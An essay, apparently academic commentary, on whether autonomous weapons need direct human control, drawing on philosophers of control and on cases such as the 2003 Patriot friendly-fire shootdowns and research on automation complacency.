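People who are free to refuse an order are also free to do worse than the order. Soldiers kill out of anger, fear and revenge. If the possibility of mercy counts in favour of human soldiers, their murders of civilians must count against them. Shany and Shereshevsky know this objection and try to avoid it by valuing the choice itself, whatever people do with it. This is a lot to ask of civilians, who may suffer from soldiers' anger while fighters benefit from their mercy, even though civilians have the stronger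 claim to protection.

Leveringhaus is more willing to accept a trade-off. He allows that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, the gain could justify the loss of human agency. Their defenders would then have to show that the reduction is large enough. This seems right, though it turns a moral objection into a question about evidence. Neither he nor Shany and Shereshevsky estimate how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill.

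The argument that a person can refuse to kill comes closest to supporting direct control. A pilot steering a drone at a fighter can turn it away at the last second. A missile's operator can refuse only until launch, so if the fighter then drops his rifle and raises his hands, he still dies. The commander of an autonomous weapon can refuse to send it but has no chance to refuse to kill a particular person.

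Still, the difference comes from being able to refuse, which doesn't require steering the missile. If the missile carried a camera and someone watching the picture could abort the attack, that person could refuse until nearly the end, even with nobody flying the missile. A sensor operator can already do something similar with the Hellfire by moving the laser spot to draw the missile off the target, if there are enough seconds left.

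Direct control has one advantage over a veto. If a pilot hesitates, the drone will probably miss, because he has to keep acting in order to kill, whereas a supervisor with an abort button has to act to save the man being attacked. Orwell showed mercy by doing nothing, and most mercy may take that form. This is a reason to prefer weapons that stay idle until someone approves the attack over weapons that attack until someone objects. But an approval button meets that condition as well as a joystick does, at least until launch.

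The strength of these arguments depends on what the person at the controls can see and how long they have to act. Leveringhaus concedes that the chance to override a weapon may be "vanishingly small" in practice, and that many weapons now in use are therefore more troubling than people assume. Horowitz describes an American air-to-air missile that pilots usually launch beyond visual range, based on radar data. The pilot could refuse to fire, but radar doesn't show the human details that might prompt a refusal.

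### The duty to protect one's own soldiers

The arguments so far concern the people whom weapons kill. Strawser, who rejects autonomous weapons, is best known for a 2010 argument about the people who use weapons, which he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, sets it out in steps. A military pursuing a morally justified goal must not expose its soldiers to more risk than necessary, unless avoiding the risk would sacrifice something more valuable. Sending a drone usually exposes them to less risk than sending a crewed aircraft or ground troops, and usually sacrifices nothing more valuable. So a military is sometimes obliged to use drones.

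The principle is hard to reject in ordinary cases. A police chief who owns a bomb-disposal robot and sends an officer to defuse the bomb by hand has done something wrong. But Strawser's conclusion applies only to military action that is just in the first place, and much of the disagreement is over whether drones really sacrifice nothing of greater value. Jenkins considers several candidates:

- Drone strikes might kill more civilians than other attacks. He considers this unsettled.
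- They might make attacking so cheap that governments do it more often. Jenkins replies that a lower cost is sometimes welcome, for instance if it had allowed someone to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994.
- Killing from complete safety might be disrespectful or unfair. But cruise missiles, long-range artillery and even cannon also let soldiers kill from a distance, and few people think those are wrong in themselves.

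The reply about Rwanda shows that making force easier to use isn't always bad, but it doesn't answer Di Nucci's complaint about what governments have done with drones. A defender of Strawser can say that this complaint is an objection to those governments' decisions, not to the principle. But the principle then gives much less support to drones as governments actually use them.

Strawser's argument is compatible with keeping a person at the controls, though it is often grouped with arguments for automation. He argues for moving the pilot out of the aircraft, but the pilot still flies it remotely. His argument therefore supports using a hand-flown drone instead of sending in a soldier.

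It is less clear whether the principle also supports a move to autonomous weapons. Strawser thought it did not, because strong enough moral reasons can override the principle and he thought the objections to autonomous weapons were that strong. A crew in Nevada also faces little risk that autonomy could remove. But the pilot of a first-person-view drone works within range of enemy weapons. A drone that could be launched from further away and find its own way would make that pilot safer, so Strawser's principle counts in its favour.

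Riesen, on the Blog of the APA, thinks the principle should cover psychological and moral risk as well as the risk of death. Soldiers suffer from depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt, and operating drones from Nevada doesn't fully protect them. Horowitz cites research that found similar rates of post-traumatic stress in drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. Riesen argues that it would be wrong to make a young person do the killing if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as well as a piloted drone does.

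By moral risk, Riesen means the risk of becoming blameworthy. He imagines a strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians, decided either by a single commander or by a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders voting in secret. Even if both are equally likely to be right, he prefers the panel, because he thinks a little guilt for each of many people is better than crushing guilt for one, just as slight pain for a hundred people is better than agony for one. Autonomous weapons would spread blame in the same way, among commanders, companies and regulators.

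The comparison with pain is doubtful. Guilt is bad for the person who feels it, as pain is, but it also has a use, since people who expect to feel guilty take more care. Riesen answers that spreading the blame can't make a machine careless. But it could make designers and commanders careless, and they would decide where to send the machine.

### Müller's case for autonomous weapons

In his chapter in *Drones and Responsibility*, Müller goes further than Strawser and defends autonomous weapons outright. He thinks they can comply with the laws of war in at least some settings, and that regulation can deal with the problem of who is responsible when they go wrong. The remaining question is whether they would do more good than harm.

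He argues that autonomous weapons would reduce the suffering of war, partly because robots don't get angry or frightened, and they don't rape. He also argues that they can let the enemy shoot first, because losing a machine costs only money. They record what they do, which makes crimes easier to prove, and people who know that a record exists tend to behave better. The drawbacks he lists are the machines' poor common sense and the danger that commanders will find it too easy to order an attack. He accepts that autonomous weapons make war more likely in the short run, but says the same is true of any weapon that only one side has. In 2016 he thought they were only minimally different from remotely operated weapons in this respect.

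The "probably" in Müller's title is an important qualification. He gives no figures for the lives saved or for the extra wars, and his conclusion depends on autonomous weapons not making war substantially more likely. He also wrote that the consequences would certainly be bad if such weapons became cheap and easy to get. That caveat matters more now than when he wrote it, because cheap drones carry out most strikes in Ukraine.

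The fighter in the yard is also a hard case for Müller. He expected machines to recognise tanks and submarines fairly easily, but thought telling a combatant from a civilian would remain very difficult for some time. In 2022, Leveringhaus was even more pessimistic. AI has improved enormously since they wrote, so neither judgment should carry much weight today. Tests of actual weapons in realistic conditions would be better evidence, and they would have to include people trying to fool the machine.

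Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if tests showed that they killed two civilians where soldiers kill three. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians can't excuse himself by pointing out that his comrades usually kill three, because he is required to kill none through negligence. On this view, comparing totals leaves out the wrong done to each victim.

This objection is aimed at people who justify weapons by adding up lives. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, try to defend autonomous weapons without doing that. They work within just war theory, in which a benefit to some people can't simply cancel a wrong to others. As Riesen describes it, they borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering as part of their approach. An authority sets a limit on how often a weapon may fail, based on moral as well as practical reasons, and makers and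 users must keep within it. A death within the limit is an accident, not a crime, if everyone has taken due care.

Critics can fairly ask who agreed to the limit, since the people who live under the weapons probably had no vote on it. But if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians, the critics' insistence on a human decision means that more civilians die. The argument from judgment may escape this problem, because good judgment is supposed to prevent wrongful deaths, but defenders of the arguments from respect and refusal have to say how many civilian deaths they would accept to have a human being decide about a combatant. Leveringhaus accepts that the human decision can be given up to save civilians, though only if autonomous weapons would bring a large humanitarian gain.

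### What supporters of human control asked for in 2025 and 2026

Public statements on the subject rarely call for direct control. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives "without human involvement" morally repugnant, but "involvement" is a vague term. Shany and Shereshevsky are more specific about wanting an operator who can intervene in the targeting decision "at some point during target engagement", either by giving the command to fire or by supervising with a veto. They don't think it is enough for people to design the weapon well or decide to deploy it.

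Under their definition, the autonomous weapon in the yard would be acceptable if someone had been watching and could have called it off. That is a weaker requirement than their argument suggests, because they prize the soldier who doesn't pull the trigger, and under supervision the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on October 30, 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He also worried that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood would obscure human responsibility. Oversight could mean approving each strike, watching with the power to veto, or setting the limits within which a weapon operates and checking the results. A commander who oversees a strike without touching the controls could therefore meet the Pope's demand as well as the drone's pilot could.

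## Having control without exercising it

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that control is a capacity. People have control of something if they are able to make it behave as they intend, even when they are doing nothing to it. Controlling is an activity, such as steering, watching or correcting. On this view, commanders who approve a strike and then sit back have control of the weapon if they are still able to make it behave as they intend. Having control and controlling are easy to confuse because they usually go together.

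Their 2014 argument against fearing machines that no one directly controls rests on this distinction. It runs roughly like this:

1. Someone can be busy controlling a thing and have no control of it.
2. Someone can have control of a thing and not be controlling it.
3. So a person who hands over the activity of controlling does not thereby lose control.
4. This is true whether the activity passes to the person's own habits or to a machine.
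5. So the absence of direct control is not, in itself, a reason to be afraid of a machine.

The words "in itself" matter, because the authors accept that direct control is sometimes safer.

### The guard, the walker and the driver

For the first step, they imagine a security guard who spends all night at the entrance of a bank. In the morning she learns that robbers got in from underneath during her shift. She was controlling all night, but she had no control over whether the money was safe. The authors admit that people may see this case differently. One could say that she controlled the door perfectly well and the robbers didn't use it. Their other example is harder to dispute. Someone who can't play tennis won't control the shot, however hard they stare at the ball and concentrate on their arm.

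The second part of the argument uses walking as an example. Adults control their steps without attending to them because they know how to walk. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the point in 1949 by describing an exception, a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind. The mountaineer thinks about every movement, tests the ground and stays ready for emergencies. People walking on a pavement do none of this, yet nobody would say they have lost control of their legs.

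A critic could also use the example of the mountaineer. On ice, the mountaineer avoids falling partly by paying attention, so he would have less control if he stopped. Actively exercising control may be unnecessary only where a lapse is unlikely to do harm, and in that respect a battlefield is more like the rock face than the pavement.

The most useful example for thinking about weapons comes from another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt. A driver lets a car coast downhill and, happy with its speed and direction, never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held in 1978 that the car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), and specifies in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that the driver must be able to intervene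 but never has to do so.

Now suppose that the brakes and steering have failed without the driver noticing. The car rolls down the same road at the same speed and the driver feels just as relaxed, but the driver has lost control. Nothing in the behaviour of the driver or the car shows this until something blocks the road. Similarly, if nobody has ever had to press a weapon's abort button, the button could have failed without anyone noticing.

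Di Nucci also notes a consequence of Frankfurt's view that bears on supervised weapons. In one of Frankfurt's thought experiments, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, which in Di Nucci's version is killing Smith. Black can manipulate Jones's brain and will do so if Jones is about to decide against killing Smith. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Di Nucci suggests that Black has still taken part, because he could have corrected or stopped Jones at any time. If so, a supervisor who watches a weapon attack and lets it proceed has also taken part in the attack, provided that the veto would have worked.

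Frankfurt used guidance to explain what makes a movement an action. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that the versions of this theory proposed so far are problematic. But the argument about machines needs only the weaker claim that people can control things they are not acting on.

### Controlling less to control more

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish two claims about delegation. The weaker is that a person who hands over the activity of controlling does not necessarily end up with less control, and the stronger is that the person may end up with more. They say they don't have to choose, since either is enough to answer someone who fears technology because it seems to take control away.

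Their case for the stronger claim begins with skill. A beginner at tennis has to look at the racket to hit the ball, while a good player doesn't. People also stop thinking about their PIN before typing it. In both cases they stop supervising themselves because they have become better at the task, so they have more control while exercising less of it.

They then apply this to the lights in their office corridor, which come on automatically when someone walks in. Members of the department no longer flip a switch, but they haven't lost control of the lights. They used to leave them on out of forgetfulness or laziness, which can no longer happen, so they arguably have more control over their energy use than before.

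The department controls its lights because its members chose automatic lighting at a meeting and could reverse the decision at another. If university administrators had imposed the lights, the members would have no control over them, even if they liked them. The authors doubt that the department also needs an off button to have control. If a visitor pointed out that a different system would save more energy, the department couldn't fairly reply that it could do nothing about it. It would have to offer to raise the matter at the next meeting. The authors are stricter about military drones, saying that a political leader who approved them but cannot shut them down no longer controls them.

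Di Nucci makes the stronger claim more boldly in *Are drones out of control?*, where he says that delegating control to a person or a system normally increases it. He compares this with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of choosing not to choose, in which people let experts, friends or relatives choose for them, sometimes for a fee, because they expect a better choice than they would have made. Di Nucci's example of a system is the lock on the bicycle he leaves in the courtyard while he writes. He could have brought the bicycle into his office or spent the day watching it, but the lock guards it better than he could and leaves him free to work.

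In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) turns his earlier claim into a paradox. People introduce software and robots to improve their control over a task, and then fear that the machines are taking control from them. He applies this to self-driving cars, video refereeing in football, medical algorithms and autonomous weapons, and also to politics, where voters hand power to representatives in order to be governed better and then feel powerless. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, quote his central statement, "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". He argues that this is because software is better at controlling than people are.

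That reason is a factual claim that has to be checked for each task. An autopilot may land a Reaper better than a distant pilot with a delayed signal, but that doesn't mean software is better at deciding whom to attack. People also delegate for reasons other than quality. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio mention in a note that a department might automate its lights because of market pressure, and a military might automate a weapon for the same reason.

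The everyday examples differ in how soon anyone can intervene, if at all, and this difference matters more for weapons. The coasting driver can change what the car is doing now. The department can vote to change its lighting policy next month, but that won't stop the lights coming on tonight. The cyclist at his desk can't do anything about a thief he doesn't notice, so his control consists entirely in having a good lock. Frankfurt's test would not put the bicycle under his guidance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The cyclist's claim to control is stronger under this definition, because he wants the bicycle to be there at five o'clock and it nearly always is.

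### Is a machine like one's own body?

Many readers will resist the fourth step of the argument, which moves from habits to machines. A drone can short-circuit and fly off, whereas legs don't usually fail like that. People also seem to know their own bodies and minds in a way they can't know equipment.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio answer that no principled line separates a person's body from external technology. They mention Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist who wears an antenna that turns colours into sounds. It would be very hard to say which of his systems are internal and which external. Bodies also malfunction, and a machine's failures may even be easier to predict, since people designed the machine but not their bodies.

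As for self-knowledge, the paper points to slips of the tongue and to experiments on priming, in which psychologists influence people's behaviour without their noticing. In one well-known experiment, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Someone can learn about such effects by reading the research, just as they can learn about a drone from its manual. Other psychologists have disputed whether the priming results replicate, so the paper counts them as support only if the research is sound. It adds that little in its argument depends on them. That seems right, because everyone has slips of the tongue, and most people have driven home by habit when they meant to go to the shops.

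These replies show that knowledge of one's own body is not of a special kind, but they do less to show that delegating to a machine is like delegating to a habit. A tennis player can stop watching the racket only after years of practice, whereas a commander can hand a task to a weapon on the first day without understanding how it works. Having delegated the task is then no evidence of control. The point about design has also weakened since 2014, because engineers who train a system on examples don't write the rules it follows and may be unable to predict how it will fail.

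### Weapons that are final, fast or hard to predict

Someone who is not steering a weapon can keep control of it by being able to step in or by knowing well enough what it will do, though weapons make both harder.

Killing someone with a remotely operated weapon is irreversible, but that alone doesn't remove the operator's control. A soldier can't call back a bullet, and people still say that a good marksman controlled the shot. He has to decide before the bullet leaves the barrel, and after that the result depends on how well he judged where it would go. With a homing missile that nobody can recall, the operator has to decide before launch. If the operator chose the right man and the missile reliably hits what its operator picked, the operator controlled the killing. A department's power to reverse a decision at its next meeting is no help here, because a government that can withdraw a weapon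 from service next month controls its arsenal but can't save the people the weapon kills this week.

Speed can make the power to intervene useless. If a supervisor's veto expires before anyone could notice a mistake, the supervisor may be prepared to intervene but can't do so effectively, as Frankfurt's condition requires. Chin and colleagues likewise list too little reaction time as one way of losing control.

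But speed also provides the best military case for the stronger claim. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, a sailor aiming a gun by hand will probably miss. A crew that switches on an automatic gun such as the Phalanx has far more control over whether the ship survives, but less over what the gun shoots at. If a friendly aircraft strays into the area the gun covers, the crew may understand the mistake only after the gun has fired.

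Unpredictable behaviour is less of a problem if a person can stop it. A dog's owner can control it by holding the lead, even without knowing when it will lunge. Without the lead, the owner's control depends on knowing the dog. If nobody can predict what a weapon will do or stop it in time, the person who sends it controls only whether to send it, and nobody controls it after that.

Predicting what a weapon will do also requires predicting the conditions where it will operate. The Harpy's users know that it will hit a radar, but they may not know that the enemy has parked one beside a school, which Frankfurt's driver would have seen. The weapon then works as designed but still produces a result its users never intended.

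### The mission and each killing

In *Are drones out of control?*, Di Nucci writes that delegating tasks to drones enhances "our control over the overall task or mission". This may well be true, but control over a mission doesn't guarantee control over each killing in it. People who worry about automated killing usually want to know whether anyone controlled the killing of a particular person.

Suppose a commander sends autonomous weapons to clear a ridge of enemy fighters. They will make about twenty attacks, and tests have shown that roughly one attack in ten kills a farmer by mistake. The commander can be almost certain that the ridge will be clear by evening. She should also expect about two farmers to die, but she doesn't know which two, and she can't save them once the weapons are on their way. She has excellent control over the mission but hardly any over whether a given farmer lives.

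Chin and colleagues observe that control exists at different levels, and that someone who loses it at a lower level may keep it at a higher one. This supports Di Nucci, since the commander can achieve her goal without managing each attack. But for the same reason, he can't infer control over the attacks from control over the mission.

A commander doesn't control each killing, whether she sends soldiers or machines that make the same number of mistakes. But each soldier has some control over his own shots and can look again before firing, while nobody has that control when she sends machines. Di Nucci's claim that it makes no difference whether one delegates to a person or a system may therefore hold for the commander, but the operation as a whole still loses the soldiers' control over individual shots.

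Di Nucci's work on the coasting driver suggests another reply. The philosopher Al Mele objected to Frankfurt that the driver must at least want or intend to coast. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home, and lets the car roll because rolling doesn't interfere with that. So a person can control a movement without any specific intention about it. By analogy, the commander could control a killing that she never specifically planned. But the driver controls the coasting because of the brake pedal, and the commander would need something like a brake for each attack.

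In a looser sense, the commander does control the farmers' deaths. Van de Poel and Sand describe a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people have a kind of control over a consequence if they control an action and could reasonably be expected to believe that the consequence may follow. The commander controlled the launch and knew that farmers might die. With this kind of control, though, she could protect any one farmer only by calling off the whole mission.

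Van de Poel and Sand also quote the political philosopher Robert Goodin on what it takes to see to it that something happens. A person must be satisfied that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change it if it isn't. A good commander runs a campaign with automated weapons in much this way, reviewing the strikes each evening and grounding the weapons if too many go wrong. These reviews give her real control over the campaign, but they can't prevent mistaken killings that happened earlier in the day.

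The inference from control over the mission to control over the killing holds in some cases. In the example of the fighter crossing a yard, the operator who launched the homing missile had chosen him as the target. Delegating the flight to the missile made it more likely that this man, and nobody else, would die, so it increased control over the killing. Di Nucci's argument is strong when people delegate only the task of hitting someone they have chosen, but it is much weaker for the autonomous weapon, whose commander also delegated the choice of target. This difference shrinks as the weapon becomes more reliable, because if it never attacked a farmer, every killing would at least be of the kind the commander intended.

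How much this matters depends on how much control people ought to have. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use "control gap" for a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the control it morally should have. There is no gap on the ridge if the commander need only control the mission, but there is a large one if someone should control each killing. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the campaign group Article 36 has asked for human control over individual attacks. Di Nucci's point about missions gives the group no reason to ask for less.

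### Drones and the threshold for using force

Di Nucci says that his own complaint about drones, that they make killing politically easier, has nothing to do with philosophical questions about control. But the two may be connected in one respect. If control is the capacity to get what one intends, armed drones gave the US government more control over killing people in remote parts of Pakistan. This bears out the stronger claim, and it is what he finds troubling. Whether more control is good depends on who has it and what they want to do.

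In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, Di Nucci (2017) looks at why drones have this effect. The usual explanation is that they spare a country's own soldiers. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu accept this explanation and argue, much as Jenkins does about Rwanda, that the effect could be welcome. They add the case of Kosovo, where fear of casualties made a humanitarian intervention less effective. Di Nucci grants that they may be right about such interventions, but replies that one would also have to count the other violence that would not have happened without drones.

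Di Nucci also doubts the explanation. Obama's warning about looking like an occupying army was more about politics than casualties. Di Nucci adds that drone strikes are harder for journalists to report on and escape some of the procedures and laws that apply to crewed operations. If he is right, drones could make force easier to use even if they didn't reduce a country's losses. They could even increase those losses, for instance by provoking terrorism against the country's civilians, whose deaths voters might not connect with the strikes. He offers no evidence that this has happened and says only that the usual arguments can't rule it out.

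The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has since studied the question using war games played by national security professionals, surveys, historical cases and archives. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) agrees that drones encourage leaders to use force, but finds that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar operations with crewed aircraft. A government feels less pressure to retaliate when it loses a drone, because no crew is lost. He gives an example in an interview for *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025). In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American spy-plane pilot Gary Powers, which wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone.

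The Powers case helps to reconcile the two explanations. Powers survived, so the political trouble came from having a live American in a Soviet prison rather than from a death. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft removes that political risk as well as the risk of casualties, and leaders may respond to both.

Lin-Greenberg warns that drones create a moral hazard, because leaders who think they are cheap will take risks they would otherwise avoid. He calls his predictions probabilistic and does not conclude that drones prevent war. Prompted by his book, Schleusener asks in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons* how democracies can build institutions that prevent unnecessary harm.

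His findings are more reassuring about crises between states than about the strikes that concern Di Nucci. A dispute can escalate only if the other side can hit back, and the people American drones targeted in Pakistan had no air force. A strike there could kill a family without leading to further fighting, and it would look like a success in a study of escalation.

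## When delegation fails and direct control is better

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think a person should keep direct, conscious control if the routine guiding their behaviour may conflict with their general goals, or if an outsider may take over the behaviour while they aren't consciously in control and direct it against their interests. This argument is about human habits, but Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio add that "with due caution" the same considerations may apply to war robots.

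A driver who means to go to the shops may drive home out of habit, but this does little harm, so nobody concludes that people should stop driving by habit. The risk of a routine conflicting with what someone intends is a stronger reason for direct control when the routine could do more harm before someone corrects it.

### Kenneth Parks

The two philosophers use a Canadian criminal case to show that losing direct conscious control can have very bad consequences. In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, aged 23, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home and attacked them in their bed. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and told the officers that he had just killed two people. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992), he had excellent relations with both of them. His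 mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant", and the family had planned a supper for that day to discuss his money troubles.

Parks said that he had been sleepwalking throughout. Five expert witnesses supported him, and the prosecution did not contradict them. The jury acquitted him of murder, the trial judge acquitted him of attempted murder, and the Supreme Court upheld the result. Canadian criminal law punishes only voluntary acts, and the prosecution has to prove voluntariness. The judges had to decide whether sleepwalking is a "disease of the mind", which would have meant a verdict of insanity instead of an outright acquittal. They held that, on the evidence in this case, it was not.

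Other courts have been less generous. *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking* (Grant and Spitz, 1993) notes that the English Court of Appeal had reached the opposite conclusion about sleepwalking in a similar case. A later court explained in *R. v. Luedecke* that, since a 1999 decision, Canadian judges have had to start from the premise that a disease of the mind caused the involuntary behaviour.

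Grant and Spitz also complain that the Chief Justice hardly discussed what Parks did. Parks drove to one particular house rather than attacking whoever was nearby, and they ask what directed the drive if his mind did not. They were criticizing the reasoning behind the acquittal, but their question also bears on control. If the experts were right, Parks drove well enough to cross a busy Toronto highway while unable to compare what he was doing with anything he wanted. A motorist in the next lane would have seen a man in control of his car. An automated weapon can likewise fly steadily, find an object and hit it precisely while doing something its commander would have forbidden.

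The comparison is limited because Parks delegated nothing. He fell asleep, and a sleepwalker cannot follow advice to stay in direct control. A commander who switches a weapon to automatic is awake and can ask beforehand what its routine might do, so Parks's acquittal does not excuse the commander. Canadian law similarly denied Parks's defence to anyone who had got into such a state by drinking voluntarily.

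### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In both cases, the weapon's routine conflicted with the goals of the people using it. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

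In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

The battery's crew had one quick way to check whether the aircraft was friendly. They sent a coded radio signal that its transponder should have answered, but got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the transponder had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about, probably a loss of power. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment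 was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. They had no wider picture of the airspace, and they had about a minute to decide.

The inquiry found several contributing causes, including the rules the Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. The programmers had based these rules on missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit an aircraft descending to land. According to the inquiry, they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. As written, the rules helped protect the battery but endangered coalition aircraft returning home.

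A person still decided to fire, so a rule that someone must approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado. The crew complied with the rules of engagement, and US Central Command concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

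After that, commanders wanted another check before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could be launched until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, a battalion officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

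An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18, and he points out that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. The standby rule was meant to give people more control, but it failed because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what the order would trigger.

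American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles and these two aircraft in the war. The aircraft made up 18 percent of the eleven engagements, a rate Hawley (2007) calls unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Patriots therefore shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

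Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because there were very few enemy missiles. With only nine, keeping mistakes below 1 percent of engagements would have required fewer than one mistaken shootdown per 450,000 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all while making the same two mistakes, about 0.2 percent of engagements would have been mistaken. The Defense Science Board similarly found that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended more operator involvement and control.

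More human control would not have prevented every such mistake. In a third incident in the same war, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they believed was an enemy missile site.

### Why a supervisor may not restore control

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to make Patriot crews more alert. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

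In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people overseeing a highly reliable automated system detected few of its failures, which they called automation complacency. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) reviews this and later work, including a 2007 study which suggests that complacency is worse when a system recommends a decision than when it only supplies information. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had something close to a recommendation, because their screen classified the aircraft as an "anti-radiation missile" and their rules of engagement specified how to respond to one.

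A more reliable machine can be safer even if it makes its supervisor complacent. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in 100 decisions and its supervisor catches 80 percent of them, leaving one uncaught mistake in every 500 decisions. Engineers then reduce the machine's error rate to one in 1,000, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 30 percent. That leaves about one uncaught mistake in every 1,400 decisions. The danger is that a planner will assume the supervisor still catches 80 percent, and so expect only one in 5,000.

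The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained much of the difficulty ten years before the complacency experiment, in a short paper called *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves the operator to check that the machine is working and, when it isn't, to take over or call someone more experienced. Designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs that nobody has planned for.

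Taking over from an automated system is hard for two reasons. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may, in Bainbridge's account, have become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and so more skill than usual. Better automation makes both problems worse, because operators get less practice and the situations that require their help are stranger.

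An Army briefing after the Iraq war described a similar loss of skill. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the briefing found that Patriot control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". The training programme was part of the cause, and the Army could have changed it without changing the automation. Hawley reports that after the Gulf War of 1991 the Army instead reduced its crews' training and experience, because it thought the Patriot had proved itself.

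Practice isn't enough if people practise the wrong thing. Army investigators criticised Patriot training for drilling crews in fixed procedures at the expense of judgment. Hawley calls such crews brittle, the word engineers use for software that fails in unfamiliar situations. This matters because Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio recommend control that is conscious as well as direct. A crew that presses the button because the drill requires it is following a routine, which can conflict with the commander's goals just as the computer's can.

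Research on civilian AI gives little reason to expect that adding a person will fix a flawed system. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public learns almost nothing from the phrase "human in the loop" about what the human can do. It cites a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Adding people made the results worse where the AI was better than they were, and the combination helped where it wasn't. It is uncertain how far this applies to a missile crew, but the findings suggest asking whether the person or the machine performs better alone before putting one in charge of checking the other.

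Hawley warns of a "dangerous middle ground" in which the machine isn't reliable enough to leave alone and the person isn't attentive or practised enough to step in when it fails. Direct control is one way to avoid this, because a pilot who is flying a drone is already paying attention and gets practice on every flight. But Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, since people who insist on approving each shot will be overwhelmed. He asks users to accept that the system can be wrong and to train on hard cases until they know when to trust it, and he asks developers to test it with real crews while they can still change the design.

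The Army took some of this advice. It added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still happened in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### When the enemy attacks the link

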